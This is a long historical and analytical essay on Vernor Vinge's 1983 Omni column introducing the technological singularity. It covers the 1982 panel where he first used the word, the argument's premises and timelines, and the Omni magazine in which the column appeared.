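# Vernor Vinge's 1983 Omni Essay on the Singularity

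## Vernor Vinge and the 1982 panel where he first used the word

In January 1983 the American magazine Omni printed a column of about 900 words by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Vinge argued that people would soon create minds greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a change that nobody living before it could foresee or understand. "The singularity" is now a common name for that idea, and the column is its earliest known use in print with this meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry begins with the column, and its editors ask readers to send in anything older. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." Many more people met the idea through a paper he gave ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity*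 (1993), which the trade magazine Locus describes as hugely influential among science-fiction writers. People remember the column mostly for being first. The blogger Socrates (2012) put a scan of the page online in *The Singularity and Schools* and offered it to readers as a small piece of history.

### A mathematics teacher who wrote in the holidays

In the summer of 1982 Vinge was 37 and had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego. *True Risks?*, by the historian Janet Abbate, relates that he taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, where he stayed for about thirty years. He had to fit his fiction around the job, and told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that even after he went back to writing more, he did it almost entirely in the summers and over Christmas. By 1982, after seventeen years, he had published only two novels and around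 a dozen shorter pieces.

Two of the shorter pieces are relevant to the column. One of them, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in *Analog* in March 1966 and was the first story Vinge sold in the United States. In it, a secret government laboratory uses a computer to raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. The reviewer Mark Olson notes in *Singularity* that the chimpanzee mostly wants to read. Vinge calls this intelligence amplification, which means making an existing mind smarter by joining it to a machine, whereas artificial intelligence would mean building a new mind from nothing. He told Blaschke that the end of the story touches on how radically things might change afterwards, though he did not yet have the word for it.

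He had set out to write the story by extrapolating from present technology. He later said, "[I] found myself precipitated over an abyss", as quoted in *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024). The trouble was that a reader can follow a chimpanzee with a human mind, but a human being given the same boost would be cleverer than the author who has to describe the character.

The other piece was "True Names", a 1981 novella about people who connect their brains to a worldwide computer network and meet there under false identities. The villain turns out to be a runaway artificial intelligence that a military project had designed to grow in power and awareness. Two of the hackers defeat it by merging with the world's computers and briefly becoming superhuman themselves. Abbate traces the plot to an experience Vinge had. He was logged in to a computer anonymously when another anonymous user started a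 conversation, and each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge gave up and signed off by claiming to be a "personality simulator" whose artificial nature would soon become obvious if they kept talking.

A friend who read the novella when it came out told Vinge it was "too far out", but when she reread it four years later she told him it was too conventional, according to Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*. People who worked with computers were quicker to like it. It was a finalist for the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, but lost to Poul Anderson's "The Saturn Game". One contributor to *SF-LOVERS Digest V6 #99* (1982), an electronic discussion list with many readers at computing laboratories, thought the wrong story had won. A few days later Teri Pettit, a programmer at Xerox, agreed in *SF-LOVERS Digest V6 #103* (1982), partly because Vinge had captured programmers'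 culture so well. Pettit took the main theme to be "the implications of machine/human symbiosis".

The most important admirer of "True Names" was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Shortly after it came out, Minsky made it the focus of a speech at a science-fiction awards banquet, and he then wrote an afterword for the second edition. He was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981–1982 (AAAI, 1984). That may well be how Vinge, a part-time novelist from San Diego, came to speak at the association's conference, although he does not say so in the interviews where he recalls it.

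### The panel in Pittsburgh

Vinge told the story of the word's origin many times. The version people usually cite comes from a January 2001 interview in Locus, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage. While he was on what he calls a scientific panel in 1982, it occurred to him that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be very different. Humans would no longer supply the creative push behind events, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He says he first used the term "technological singularity" there, and then "did a 900-word piece about that in '83 in Omni".

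Vinge doesn't name the conference in the Locus passage, but two years later he told Blaschke it was AAAI-82, the association's annual meeting, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to AAAI, the meeting ran from 18 to 20 August 1982 at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. If Vinge has the occasion right, he used the word there about four or five months before it appeared in Omni.

His other recollections are consistent with this. The earliest is Vinge (1998), *Singularity*, a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list in September 1998. While discussing a scenario in which humanity and its machines together make up one superhuman organism, Vinge mentioned in passing that a member of the audience at AAAI-82 "said he figured this version had happened centuries ago". He does not mention a panel or the word's first use in the message, but by his account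 he was at the conference with an audience arguing about superhuman intelligence.

In March 2008 Vinge gave a fuller account to the technologist David Orban, who published a transcript after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Vinge again placed the story at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982, and added that he talked there with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he had not met before. Moravec already knew the argument and accepted all of it except the word "singularity". He said the change would feel smooth and perfectly clear to somebody taking part in it, and "I intend to ride that curve".

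The panellists' names come from a March 2012 Wired interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*. Vinge recalls "a conference with Marvin Minsky" and several science-fiction writers on the panel, naming Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan (James P. Hogan, who wrote novels about computers and space). His wording leaves it slightly unclear whether Minsky sat on the panel or was only at the conference. In the same interview, he repeats Moravec's line about riding the curve but credits it to an unnamed friend in robotics.

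Vinge gives the same year and kind of event over fourteen years of retelling, and the same place whenever he names one, with only small slips. For example, when Blaschke asks him whether his idea of the singularity has changed, Vinge talks about the time "since 1981", though he had said 1982 a moment earlier.

What exactly came to him on the panel is less settled. In the Locus version it sounds as if the thought itself arrived there. In the Wired version the thought had been in circulation since the 1950s and only the word was new. It struck him, probably while he was speaking, that the situation was a little like a black hole, and he says the term was the only thing he contributed that "made a special difference". The Wired version is easier to believe. A man who had felt the abyss while writing "Bookworm, Run!" in the 1960s did not need a conference in 1982 to discover it. (He also learned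 afterwards that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in technological history decades earlier, in a somewhat different sense.)

This account rests entirely on Vinge's memory. All five tellings are his, the first came sixteen years after the event, and Sheckley and Hogan are named only after thirty years. No programme, recording or report of the panel from 1982 has turned up. AAAI lists the meeting's organisers but no panels. ML Anthology's *AAAI 1982* lists the 104 printed papers, but a list of research papers is unlikely to include a discussion among novelists. The SF-LOVERS contributors who argued about "True Names" that December, some four months after the conference, don't mention the panel when they discuss the story, but they were arguing about the Hugo, so the omission means little.

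There is no particular reason to doubt Vinge's account. He gained almost nothing by the claim, since the column already gave him priority in print, and he readily credited people who had the idea before him. But a careful chronology would list the panel as "August 1982, by his own later account" and the column as January 1983.

### What the word meant before he borrowed it

Speaking to a conference on accelerating change in September 2005, Vinge (2005) gave two sources for the term, mathematics and physics.

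In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. In the simplest cases, the function's value grows without limit as it approaches that point. For example, if t is time in years, y = 1/(10 − t) is 0.1 at t = 0, 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9 and 100 at t = 9.99. The curve has a singularity at t = 10, where y would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

People often describe the technological singularity as the result of exponential growth, which is a different thing. An exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Suppose one also starts at 0.1 and doubles every year:

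| t (years) | 1/(10 − t) | 0.1, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 51.2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 95.5 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 101.7 |
| 9.999 | 1,000 | 102.3 |
| 10 | no value | 102.4 |

The exponential curve is far ahead for almost the whole ten years, until 1/(10 − t) overtakes it in the last few days. The curves differ in how long each doubling takes. The exponential always takes one year to double, so at any date it has doubled a finite number of times and has a finite value. That value is about 105,000 at t = 20 and has thirty digits at t = 100. With 1/(10 − t), the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, halving each time. These intervals add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 10.

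An exponential trend in computer speed never produces a singularity in this literal sense, however steep it is. A singularity requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, as it might if better machines designed still better machines faster and faster. Some researchers have looked for one in real data. Vinge's reading list for the 2005 talk includes a paper by Johansen and Sornette on a "finite-time singularity" in world population and economic indices. He commented that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

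His own claim was looser. The 2005 slides define the mathematical sense as "A place where some regularity property is lost", and he added that nothing there need become infinite. Mathematicians do use the word that way. The graph of the absolute value of t is a V with its point at zero. Its height there is finite, but the slope jumps from −1 to +1 and is undefined at the point itself. Someone who had seen only the left arm of the V would predict the right arm wrongly. This is closer to what Vinge meant than a curve running off to infinity, so the objection that no physical quantity can become infinite does not refute him.

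The physical sense of "singularity" comes from black holes. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, enough matter in a small enough space collapses without end. At the centre of the resulting black hole, the equations break down into infinite density and infinite curvature of space and time, and this breakdown is called the singularity. Physicists mostly take it as a sign that the theory no longer works there and that a better theory would give a different result.

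The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity. No signal from inside it can reach an outside observer, because even light cannot escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. There is no physical surface there. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole could cross the horizon without noticing and could still receive messages from home, but no reply would arrive. The horizon limits what outsiders can learn, whereas at the singularity the known laws of physics fail for every observer.

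Vinge drew on both the singularity and the event horizon. In the column he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which is the singularity proper, and the 2005 slides describe the physical sense as a place where "the rules profoundly change". But he told Wired that he thought of black holes because only a few kinds of information come out of one, which is a property of the horizon. When Orban put the event-horizon reading to him in 2008, he accepted it and said he was probably more strongly on that side than most people. The horizon is the better image for a future that cannot be seen from here, and it is compatible with Moravec's complaint about the word, since a traveller can cross a horizon without a jolt.

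## What the January 1983 column says, claim by claim

The passage that people quote from the column is five sentences long, about ninety of its nine hundred words, and appears in the second column of page 10. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints it. Vinge begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When this happens, he writes, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole, and the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". He believes the singularity "already haunts" a number of his fellow science-fiction writers because it rules out any realistic picture of an interstellar future. A writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between", presumably to slow progress enough that readers can still recognise the world.

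Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, quote Vinge as saying that the process of making such minds "cannot yet be predicted" and is "not important". Both phrases are quoted here second-hand from *Making AI Inevitable*, their study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI.

According to later accounts of the column, Vinge also describes a barrier to any clear view of the future and takes the apparent silence of the universe as a hint about what happens to other intelligent species. In these accounts, he says it would matter little whether people worked in silicon or DNA, and that people will achieve in a fraction of the time an advance that took evolution millions of years. These four points are also second-hand, and they are paraphrased, so they deserve less weight than the quoted sentences. Anyone can check them against Josh Calder's scan of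 the column, which Socrates put online.

### The argument in order

Written out as premises and a conclusion, with one step that Vinge leaves unstated, the argument goes like this:

1. People will create intelligences greater than their own.
2. They will do so soon.
3. Nobody can yet predict the means, and the means is not important.
4. The advance will be far faster than the biological evolution that produced human intelligence.
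5. (Unstated.) Greater minds will then drive events, and people will be unable to follow what they do.
6. Therefore human history will become impenetrable to us.

The conclusion follows from the first premise and the unstated step alone. "Soon" only sets the date. If people needed five hundred years to build a greater mind, the same reasoning would apply to the twenty-fifth century, though few Omni readers would have worried about it. Vinge discusses means and evolution to make the first two premises believable. For the unstated step, he offers the black hole image and the troubles of science-fiction writers.

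Some later readers find more in the column than its five sentences contain. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces present-day warnings of human extinction back to it, and gives its mechanism as recursive self-improvement, in which people design an AI that can improve its own design, the improved system designs a better one, and the process runs away. But Vinge predicts there that people will lose their understanding of the world, not that they will die, and they might live quite comfortably in a world nobody understood. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism of I. J. Good's 1965 paper, and it would be odd for Vinge to rely on it here while calling the means unimportant.

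What a reader has to accept depends on whether the loop is part of the argument. Someone who believes that biologists will one day raise human intelligence well above its present limit accepts Vinge's first premise. That person can still reject the intelligence explosion, because they may doubt that the improved people would then improve themselves again and again at increasing speed.

### What counts as a greater intelligence

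Vinge writes "intelligences" rather than "machines" or "computers". The word would cover a computer program, a person with a computer wired into the brain, or a more capable version of the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!". This helps his case, because a critic who thinks silicon can never support a mind can object to only some of these possibilities.

Vinge doesn't say how much greater the new minds must be, or at what. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* explains his phrase as a system "exceeding human ability across all cognitive tasks", a much stricter requirement than the column sets. A mind five per cent better than the best human at everything would satisfy his phrase, and the world would probably stay recognisable for a while afterwards.

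For the argument to work, a greater intelligence must be a mind that exceeds the best human minds in general ability, by enough that they can't catch up with its reasoning by taking longer over it. On the loosest reading, greater intelligence arrived long ago. Vinge himself said in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He had a point, since no single person knows how to make a jet airliner from raw materials, but a large enough group of people does it routinely. If such a group counted as an intelligence greater than our own, the first premise would already be true and the conclusion false, because historians write intelligible books about aircraft companies.

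People could create such a mind only if human intelligence is well below the highest level possible and people are clever enough to build something above it. The first condition is fairly easy to believe. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and its signals travel far more slowly than those in a wire. Nobody has a good reason to think evolution found the best possible mind within those limits. The second condition is much harder to establish, and in the quoted sentences Vinge asserts it without citing an experiment, a working system or a trend.

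Vinge did cite a trend ten years later. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he writes that computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he bases his forecast largely on it. This gave sceptics something specific to dispute, such as whether faster hardware brings more intelligent software, while the 1983 column had offered them only Vinge's confidence. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend mostly on people's views of history and technological change, and much less on facts about the machines. The passage quoted from the column fits that description well.

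If later accounts are right, the column cites the silence of the universe, which would be one piece of evidence from outside Vinge's own judgement. The galaxy is old and has many stars, so other civilisations should have had time to spread or at least send signals, yet astronomers have found none. This puzzle is known as Fermi's paradox. Vinge did make this connection later, in a 1995 *Wired* interview with the magazine's editor Kevin Kelly, which Kelly (2010) put online as *Singular Visionary*. He offered the singularity as a possible answer to the paradox, suggesting that other species may have turned into something we wouldn't recognise.

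The quiet sky is weak support, because it would be just as quiet if life were very rare, the distances were too great, or technological species tended to destroy themselves. A species that had built greater minds might well become easier to see, since it would have more knowledge and energy.

### How Vinge could be surer of the outcome than of any route

Someone can consistently be confident that people will do something while admitting that nobody can predict how. Before a horse race, a bookmaker is nearly certain that some horse will win but unsure which one. The comparison makes Vinge's position look a little stronger than it is, because a technical search, unlike a race, can end without a winner. The overall chance of an invention depends on how many routes there are, how promising each one is, and whether they tend to fail together.

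In 1993, Vinge named four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. People might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman mind. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. In the abstract, he called the existence of several means "another reason for having confidence" that the event will occur. His 2005 talk covers a similar range of possibilities, including the internet, human-computer interfaces and the biological sciences.

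Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success within some period, and that the routes succeed or fail independently. Each route then has a 70 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 76 per cent, or odds of roughly three to one, even though each route on its own is more likely to fail than to succeed.

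But the first three routes aren't independent, because according to the same abstract they "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware". Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that hardware keeps improving for long enough. If it does, each of the three computer routes has a 50 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the chance that at least one of the three works is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent if they were independent. Adding biology as a separate 30 per cent chance brings the total to 67 per cent, down from 76.

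The result falls further as the routes share more of their risks. In every row of this table, each of the four routes has a 30 per cent chance when taken alone:

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All four are independent | 76% |
| The three computer routes share a 60% condition; biology is separate | 67% |
| All four share a 60% condition | 56% |
| The three computer routes succeed or fail as one; biology is separate | 51% |
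| All four succeed or fail as one | 30% |

If every route depends on the same condition, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance that the condition holds, however many routes there are. For example, if the condition has a 60 per cent chance of holding, and each route then independently has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, four routes give a 56 per cent chance of at least one success and ten give 59.9 per cent. A long list of routes is therefore a good answer to someone who doubts one of them, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts the shared condition.

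At least two conditions of this kind are plausible. Fisher and Severini take them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that present trends in technology must continue and that superintelligence must be feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely but not guaranteed. If minds much better than ours are impossible for some undiscovered reason, then computers, networks, interfaces and biology will all fail to produce them.

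A large war could also stop every route. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge warned that catastrophes threatening human existence were "still out there" and that avoiding them should come first in long-term thinking. He was sceptical of some well-known predictions about nuclear war, including the claim that smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter", but stressed how uncertain the effects of an all-out exchange were.

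The central point of Vinge's remark about the means is therefore sound, but he needed some reason to think the shared conditions would hold, and he gives none in the quoted passage. The remark also combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. He says the means "cannot yet be predicted", which is about what people knew in 1983, and that it is "not important", a claim about consequences that is much easier to doubt.

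The route to greater intelligence may affect who can understand the world afterwards. If people build a separate machine that is far more intelligent than they are, the world may pass beyond the understanding of all of them. If they enhance their own brains, some of them will be on the other side of the change, like the hackers in "True Names", and may understand the world better than before. "Our understanding" therefore means something different in each case. The route may also affect the speed of the change. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which is gradual, from a hard one, which is sudden. People in a soft takeoff would have some time to notice problems and correct them. Perhaps Vinge meant only that the means doesn't matter to whether a singularity occurs, which is easier to defend.

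### Faster than evolution

The comparison with evolution gives some reason to expect that the wait will be short by biological standards. Vinge explained why in the 1993 paper, which Carnegie Mellon University hosts as *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*. Natural selection tests every variation on living animals, through which of them leave offspring, while people can imagine a variation and reject it in their heads. Vinge says this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and that computers able to run such trials much faster still would bring another similar jump.

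Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the advance will come "soon". Our ancestors' brains grew from about the size of an ape's to their present size over roughly the last two million years. A process a thousand times faster would need two thousand years for an equal advance. To finish within a century, people would have to work 20,000 times faster than evolution did, and to finish within thirty years, about 67,000 times faster. Such figures aren't absurd for engineering, but the comparison alone doesn't establish whether the right multiple is one thousand, which puts the advance around the year 4000, or one hundred thousand, which puts it in the early 2000s.

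Another difficulty is that evolution's slowness has little to do with how hard it is to design a mind. Intelligence was not a goal of evolution, and for most lineages a larger brain was a waste of food. People can work toward a goal, which is why they went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years, but they have to know enough to reach it. The stars have run on nuclear fusion for billions of years, yet by 1983 physicists had worked for about three decades on a fusion power station without getting one. Vinge's premise is believable as a statement about how fast people solve the problems they are able to solve. His first premise has to establish whether building a greater mind is one of those problems.

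### What "soon" commits him to

Vinge names no year in the passage, so no particular date could prove him wrong. One reader could take "soon" to mean twenty years and another eighty, and both readings would fit the word.

Taken literally, the sentence about nuclear war sets an outer limit on when the singularity will come, though Vinge may not have intended it as a forecast. If a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war to keep its world intelligible, then without such a war the singularity should come within about a century, by 2083.

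His later statements are narrower. In 1993 he expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years", which gives 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which are 22 and 47 years after the column. In the 1995 interview with Kelly he spoke of the change coming "within 50 years", which allows until 2045. He may have had a different timescale in mind in 1983, but these figures from the 1990s make it likely that he meant decades. Five years would have been an extraordinary claim about the computers of 1983, and a change two centuries away would have given science-fiction writers little reason to be haunted by it.

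Vinge gave the range from 2005 to 2030 in reply to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years. Someone can repeat a forecast of "thirty years from now" for a whole career without being proved wrong, because the date keeps moving forward. Vinge had not named years in the column, so giving the range made his forecast possible to check.

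Repeating "soon" for decades can be honest, however. Suppose somebody believes that a breakthrough has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened in the years before. The average wait is then 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 years, and stays there until the breakthrough arrives. That person could say "about thirty years" in 1953 and again in 1983. Vinge couldn't use this defence for his 1993 forecast, because he based it on a rising hardware curve, which reaches any given level at a particular time. If computers pass that level and nothing much happens, that counts against the forecast.

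The hardware curve made "soon" more specific than it was in the column. Vinge argued in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* that expecting human-level intelligence before hardware was as powerful as a human brain was probably foolish, though he allowed for a "farfetched possibility" that weaker hardware would be enough if people gave up speed. Until then, he expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press". This is a fair warning against judging the idea too early, but it is also convenient for him, because a decade or two without visible progress would not count against him.

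"Soon" also fits badly with the claim that the means is unimportant. A person can be confident that greater intelligence will arrive *eventually* without choosing a route, but to say *when*, they need some idea of how far along each route people are and how fast they are moving. Progress in computer engineering has little to do with progress in genetics. In 1993 Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which is relevant to three of his four routes. In the quoted parts of the column he gives neither a route nor a trend, so "soon" is the least supported part of his argument.

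### Whether he claimed that it was inevitable

Fisher and Severini call the column "the first published statement asserting the inevitability of the coming technological singularity". They say Vinge argued that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical process leading to it. They place him among the "strong transformationalists", who hold that technology is bound to transform humanity radically. "Weak transformationalists" such as Bostrom think this is likely if certain conditions hold.

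Much of the wording suggests that Vinge considered the event inevitable. He writes "we will" rather than "we may", and begins the next sentence with "When this happens", taking the event for granted as he turns to its consequences. The only "I believe" in the passage applies to the feelings of science-fiction writers. Calling the means "not important" also suggests that he expected the same outcome even if any particular project failed.

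But a writer can flatly predict an event without claiming that it is inevitable. "Will" can describe an event with a 90 per cent chance, especially in a 900-word magazine column. The quoted passage also mentions a nuclear war, which could prevent or delay the singularity. A writer can use a war to keep the future intelligible only if the war would interrupt the progress that leads to greater minds. Nuclear war was also a real danger in the winter of 1982–83.

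His later statements lean the same way, though he may have become more cautious with age, and none of them proves what he thought in 1983. In the 1995 interview he qualified the claim with "if we ever succeed". In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), given to a conference of computer professionals, he presented the singularity as one of several scenarios for the future and thought it "the most likely of the non-disasters". That is a weaker claim than it may seem. If disaster had a 30 per cent chance, and three non-disasters had chances of 30, 25 and 15 per cent, the singularity could be the most likely of the three and still have only a 30 per cent chance.

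"Inevitable" fits the 1993 paper better. In that paper, Vinge calls the coming of the singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. Fisher and Severini themselves note that the argument from competition was new in 1993. Competition would make the singularity hard to prevent, because a government or company that held back would expect a rival to go ahead. Even in 1993, Vinge attached a condition, writing that the singularity will happen if it can.

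## Omni magazine and its First Word column

Vinge published this argument in *Omni*, a large, glossy American monthly that mixed science reporting with science fiction and the paranormal. Kathy Keeton and Bob Guccione, the publisher of the pornographic magazine *Penthouse*, launched it in October 1978. The SF Encyclopedia's *Omni* entry describes it as *Penthouse*'s sister periodical. The Awl's *The Future According To 1981* credits the idea for the magazine to Keeton, a South African ballet student turned exotic dancer who first caught Guccione's attention by reading the *Financial Times* between sets and later married him.

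*Penthouse* funded *Omni* and supplied much of its look. Guccione was also *Omni*'s design director, and *The Awl*'s reviewer remembers noticing as a teenager that the two magazines had the same layout. Butler (2023), in *OMNI Magazine, Issue 1*, recalls that *Omni*'s heavy, textured paper never left ink on the fingers.

Keeton had a strong interest in parapsychology, dreams and predictions, and the magazine reflected it from the start. The first issue had an interview with the physicist Freeman Dyson and an article on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but also a piece on the Shroud of Turin and a column called "UFO Update". The editors showed some skepticism by giving the first UFO column to James Oberg, who had a reputation for debunking such reports. The paranormal became more prominent in later years. According to Vice's *OMNI*, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in the 1990s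 to ask whether Omni was getting "a little too credulous about UFOs", and the editor, Keith Ferrell, replied that it was, but only on the covers.

Ben Bova, who edited Omni until September 1981, told Vice that it was "not a science magazine" but "a magazine about the future". He reasoned that people think of science as they think of spinach, good for them but dull, while the future is more like lemon meringue pie. Writers therefore presented ordinary research in terms of what it might lead to.

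Omni usually printed only two or three stories an issue, but it paid science fiction's highest rates. Kirkus Reviews cites the magazine historian Mike Ashley for a range of $800 to $1,250 a story, four times what Bova could pay as editor of *Analog*. Vinge worried in his column that the prospect of superhuman intelligence made some science fiction harder to write, but much of Omni's fiction wasn't of that kind. SF Encyclopedia notes that the magazine didn't put a high premium on hard science, and its early stories included one about a vampire.

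### How many people could have read it

According to SF Encyclopedia, Omni's circulation peaked at over a million in 1988 and was a quarter lower by 1994. Vinge's column appeared in January 1983, five years before the peak, so the peak figure doesn't give the magazine's circulation at the time.

The nearest evidence for Omni's circulation is indirect. Science for the People's *How Magazines Cover Sex Difference Research* gives a combined circulation of 2.3 million for the five most popular science magazines, including Omni. The figure dates from about 1984, since another of the five was *Science 84*, which changed its name with the year. An equal share would be 460,000 copies. If Omni had sold a million, the other four would have averaged only 325,000. A cautious estimate for Vinge's issue is several hundred thousand copies.

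Bova's recollection that "millions" read Omni every month doesn't contradict this, because several people may read one copy. If Omni sold 700,000 copies, for example, two million readers would mean just under three per copy. No one knows how many of them read page 10.

British readers could also buy the column. Omni had a British edition from the beginning, but from early 1980 its First Word page usually differed from the American one. SF Encyclopedia dates the return to shared contents to the first or second number of volume 5 (October or November 1982), and Vinge's column appeared in number 4. If it had run a year earlier, the British edition would probably have carried a different column.

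### The January 1983 issue

The issue, volume 5, number 4, had 132 pages and cost $2.50. Author Wars' bibliographic record *Omni, January 1983* lists Dick Teresi as executive editor and Ellen Datlow as fiction editor. The cover painting also appears on an edition of Stephen King's horror collection *Night Shift*. The fiction included Kate Wilhelm's "The Mind of Medea", which Author Wars' *The Mind of Medea* lists as a nominee for best novelette in the annual Locus poll.

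The issue also carried a long interview with John Lilly, a brain researcher who had left the US National Institutes of Health to study dolphins. Lilly built the first isolation tank in 1954 to find out what a brain does without outside stimulation, and from 1964 he took LSD while floating in it. Hooper (1983), in *John Lilly*, reports that Lilly was convinced dolphins were more intelligent than people. Vinge's essay in the same issue predicted that humans would soon create minds greater than their own.

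Lilly was trying to talk to dolphins. Human speech lies between about 300 and 3,000 hertz, and dolphins call to one another at roughly ten times those frequencies. His team used an Apple II computer to play sounds into the water and a second computer to analyse the dolphins' replies. When Hooper asked how long it would take to break through the barrier between the species, Lilly answered "About five years". He expected to have a human/dolphin dictionary by then, but nobody had one in 1988.

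Two other details of the interview are close to Vinge's subject. Lilly called his tank a "black hole in psychophysical space", so the issue used a black hole as a metaphor at least twice. While Hooper was at the house, someone called to ask about the "solid-state entities", which in Lilly's writings are intelligences that grow out of human electronics and become hostile to living things. Vinge's prediction was more sober, but a casual reader had little reason to put the two men in different categories.

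### The First Word page

First Word was the opinion page at the front of the magazine, after the first advertisements. Vinge lists his contribution as an "OpEd piece". FantLab's *Omni, January 1985* lists the contents of a typical issue from those years, with First Word on page 6, before the short departments and the monthly columns on subjects such as space. A matching page called Last Word closed many issues. In May 1981 the magician James Randi used it to give mock awards for believing in the paranormal.

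The page began largely as an editor's letter. Bova wrote it in February and March 1980, according to a contents list at Emory University, and in May 1981 he used it to defend science fiction as a way to examine the future. But guests had also begun writing it by then. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who campaigned for colonies in space, wrote the July 1980 column. The table lists some of the other guests.

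| Issue | Author | Known for | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | Frank Herbert | Novelist, author of *Dune* | Emory University |
| October 1980 | Kathy Keeton | Co-founder of Omni | Author Wars |
| May 1982 | Edwin E. Kintner | Former head of the US government's magnetic fusion programme | Author Wars |
| January 1983 | Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction |
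| March 1983 | Robert W. Prehoda | Writer on technological forecasting and life extension | Author Wars |
| April 1983 | Marvin Minsky | Co-founder of AI research | Author Wars |
| June 1984 | G. A. Keyworth II | President Reagan's science adviser | Author Wars |
| May 1985 | Marvin Minsky | As above | Author Wars |
| July 1986 | Arthur C. Clarke | Novelist, author of *2001* | Author Wars |

Vinge was one of the least famous people on this list. How he came to write for the page is unknown, but Robert Sheckley or Minsky could have recommended him to the editors. Vinge remembered Sheckley as a fellow panellist in 1982 and said Minsky was at the same conference. Sheckley had been Omni's fiction editor until September 1981, and Minsky, who admired "True Names", wrote First Word three months after Vinge. Alternatively, someone at Omni may have read "True Names", or Vinge may have sent the piece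 in himself.

Author Wars' *First Word (Omni, Apr 1983)* doesn't give the subject of Minsky's column, so it is no evidence that he answered Vinge or even wrote about AI. Minsky had set out his views on AI the previous autumn in a longer essay, *Why People Think Computers Can't*, published in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He disputed the common belief that a computer only appears to think, because it merely follows its programmer's orders and has no idea what it is doing. He was addressing whether machines could think at all, which Vinge took for granted in his first premise.

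### What a single page did to the argument

Vinge had about 900 words, too few for a survey of AI research. The format didn't call for references or mathematics, and no critic's reply ran alongside the essay. A journal would probably have sent the piece to reviewers, and one of them would surely have asked what "soon" meant and why anyone should believe it. An Omni reader with the same question could write a letter, but it might take months to appear, if the editors printed it at all.

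The column's short length explains only some of the gaps in the argument. Vinge couldn't have weighed each of the four routes in his 1993 paper, but he had room for its hardware trend and its range of dates, which together take perhaps two dozen words. Perhaps he hadn't yet settled on a date, or saw no need for one in a magazine that published bold forecasts every month.

A longer article in Omni gave O'Neill room for detailed forecasts. His feature "2081", in the May 1981 issue, discusses five technologies that he expected to change society over the next hundred years: computers, automation, space colonies, communications and energy. The Awl quotes his prediction that long before 2081 a machine "the size of a business card" would store the contents of a good-sized library. Unlike Vinge's "soon", this prediction can be checked, because it gives a size, a quantity and a latest date. A library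 of 100,000 books, at about a megabyte of plain text each, would take up about 100 gigabytes, and memory cards smaller than a postage stamp now hold several times as much. O'Neill was right about storage but has so far been wrong about space colonies.

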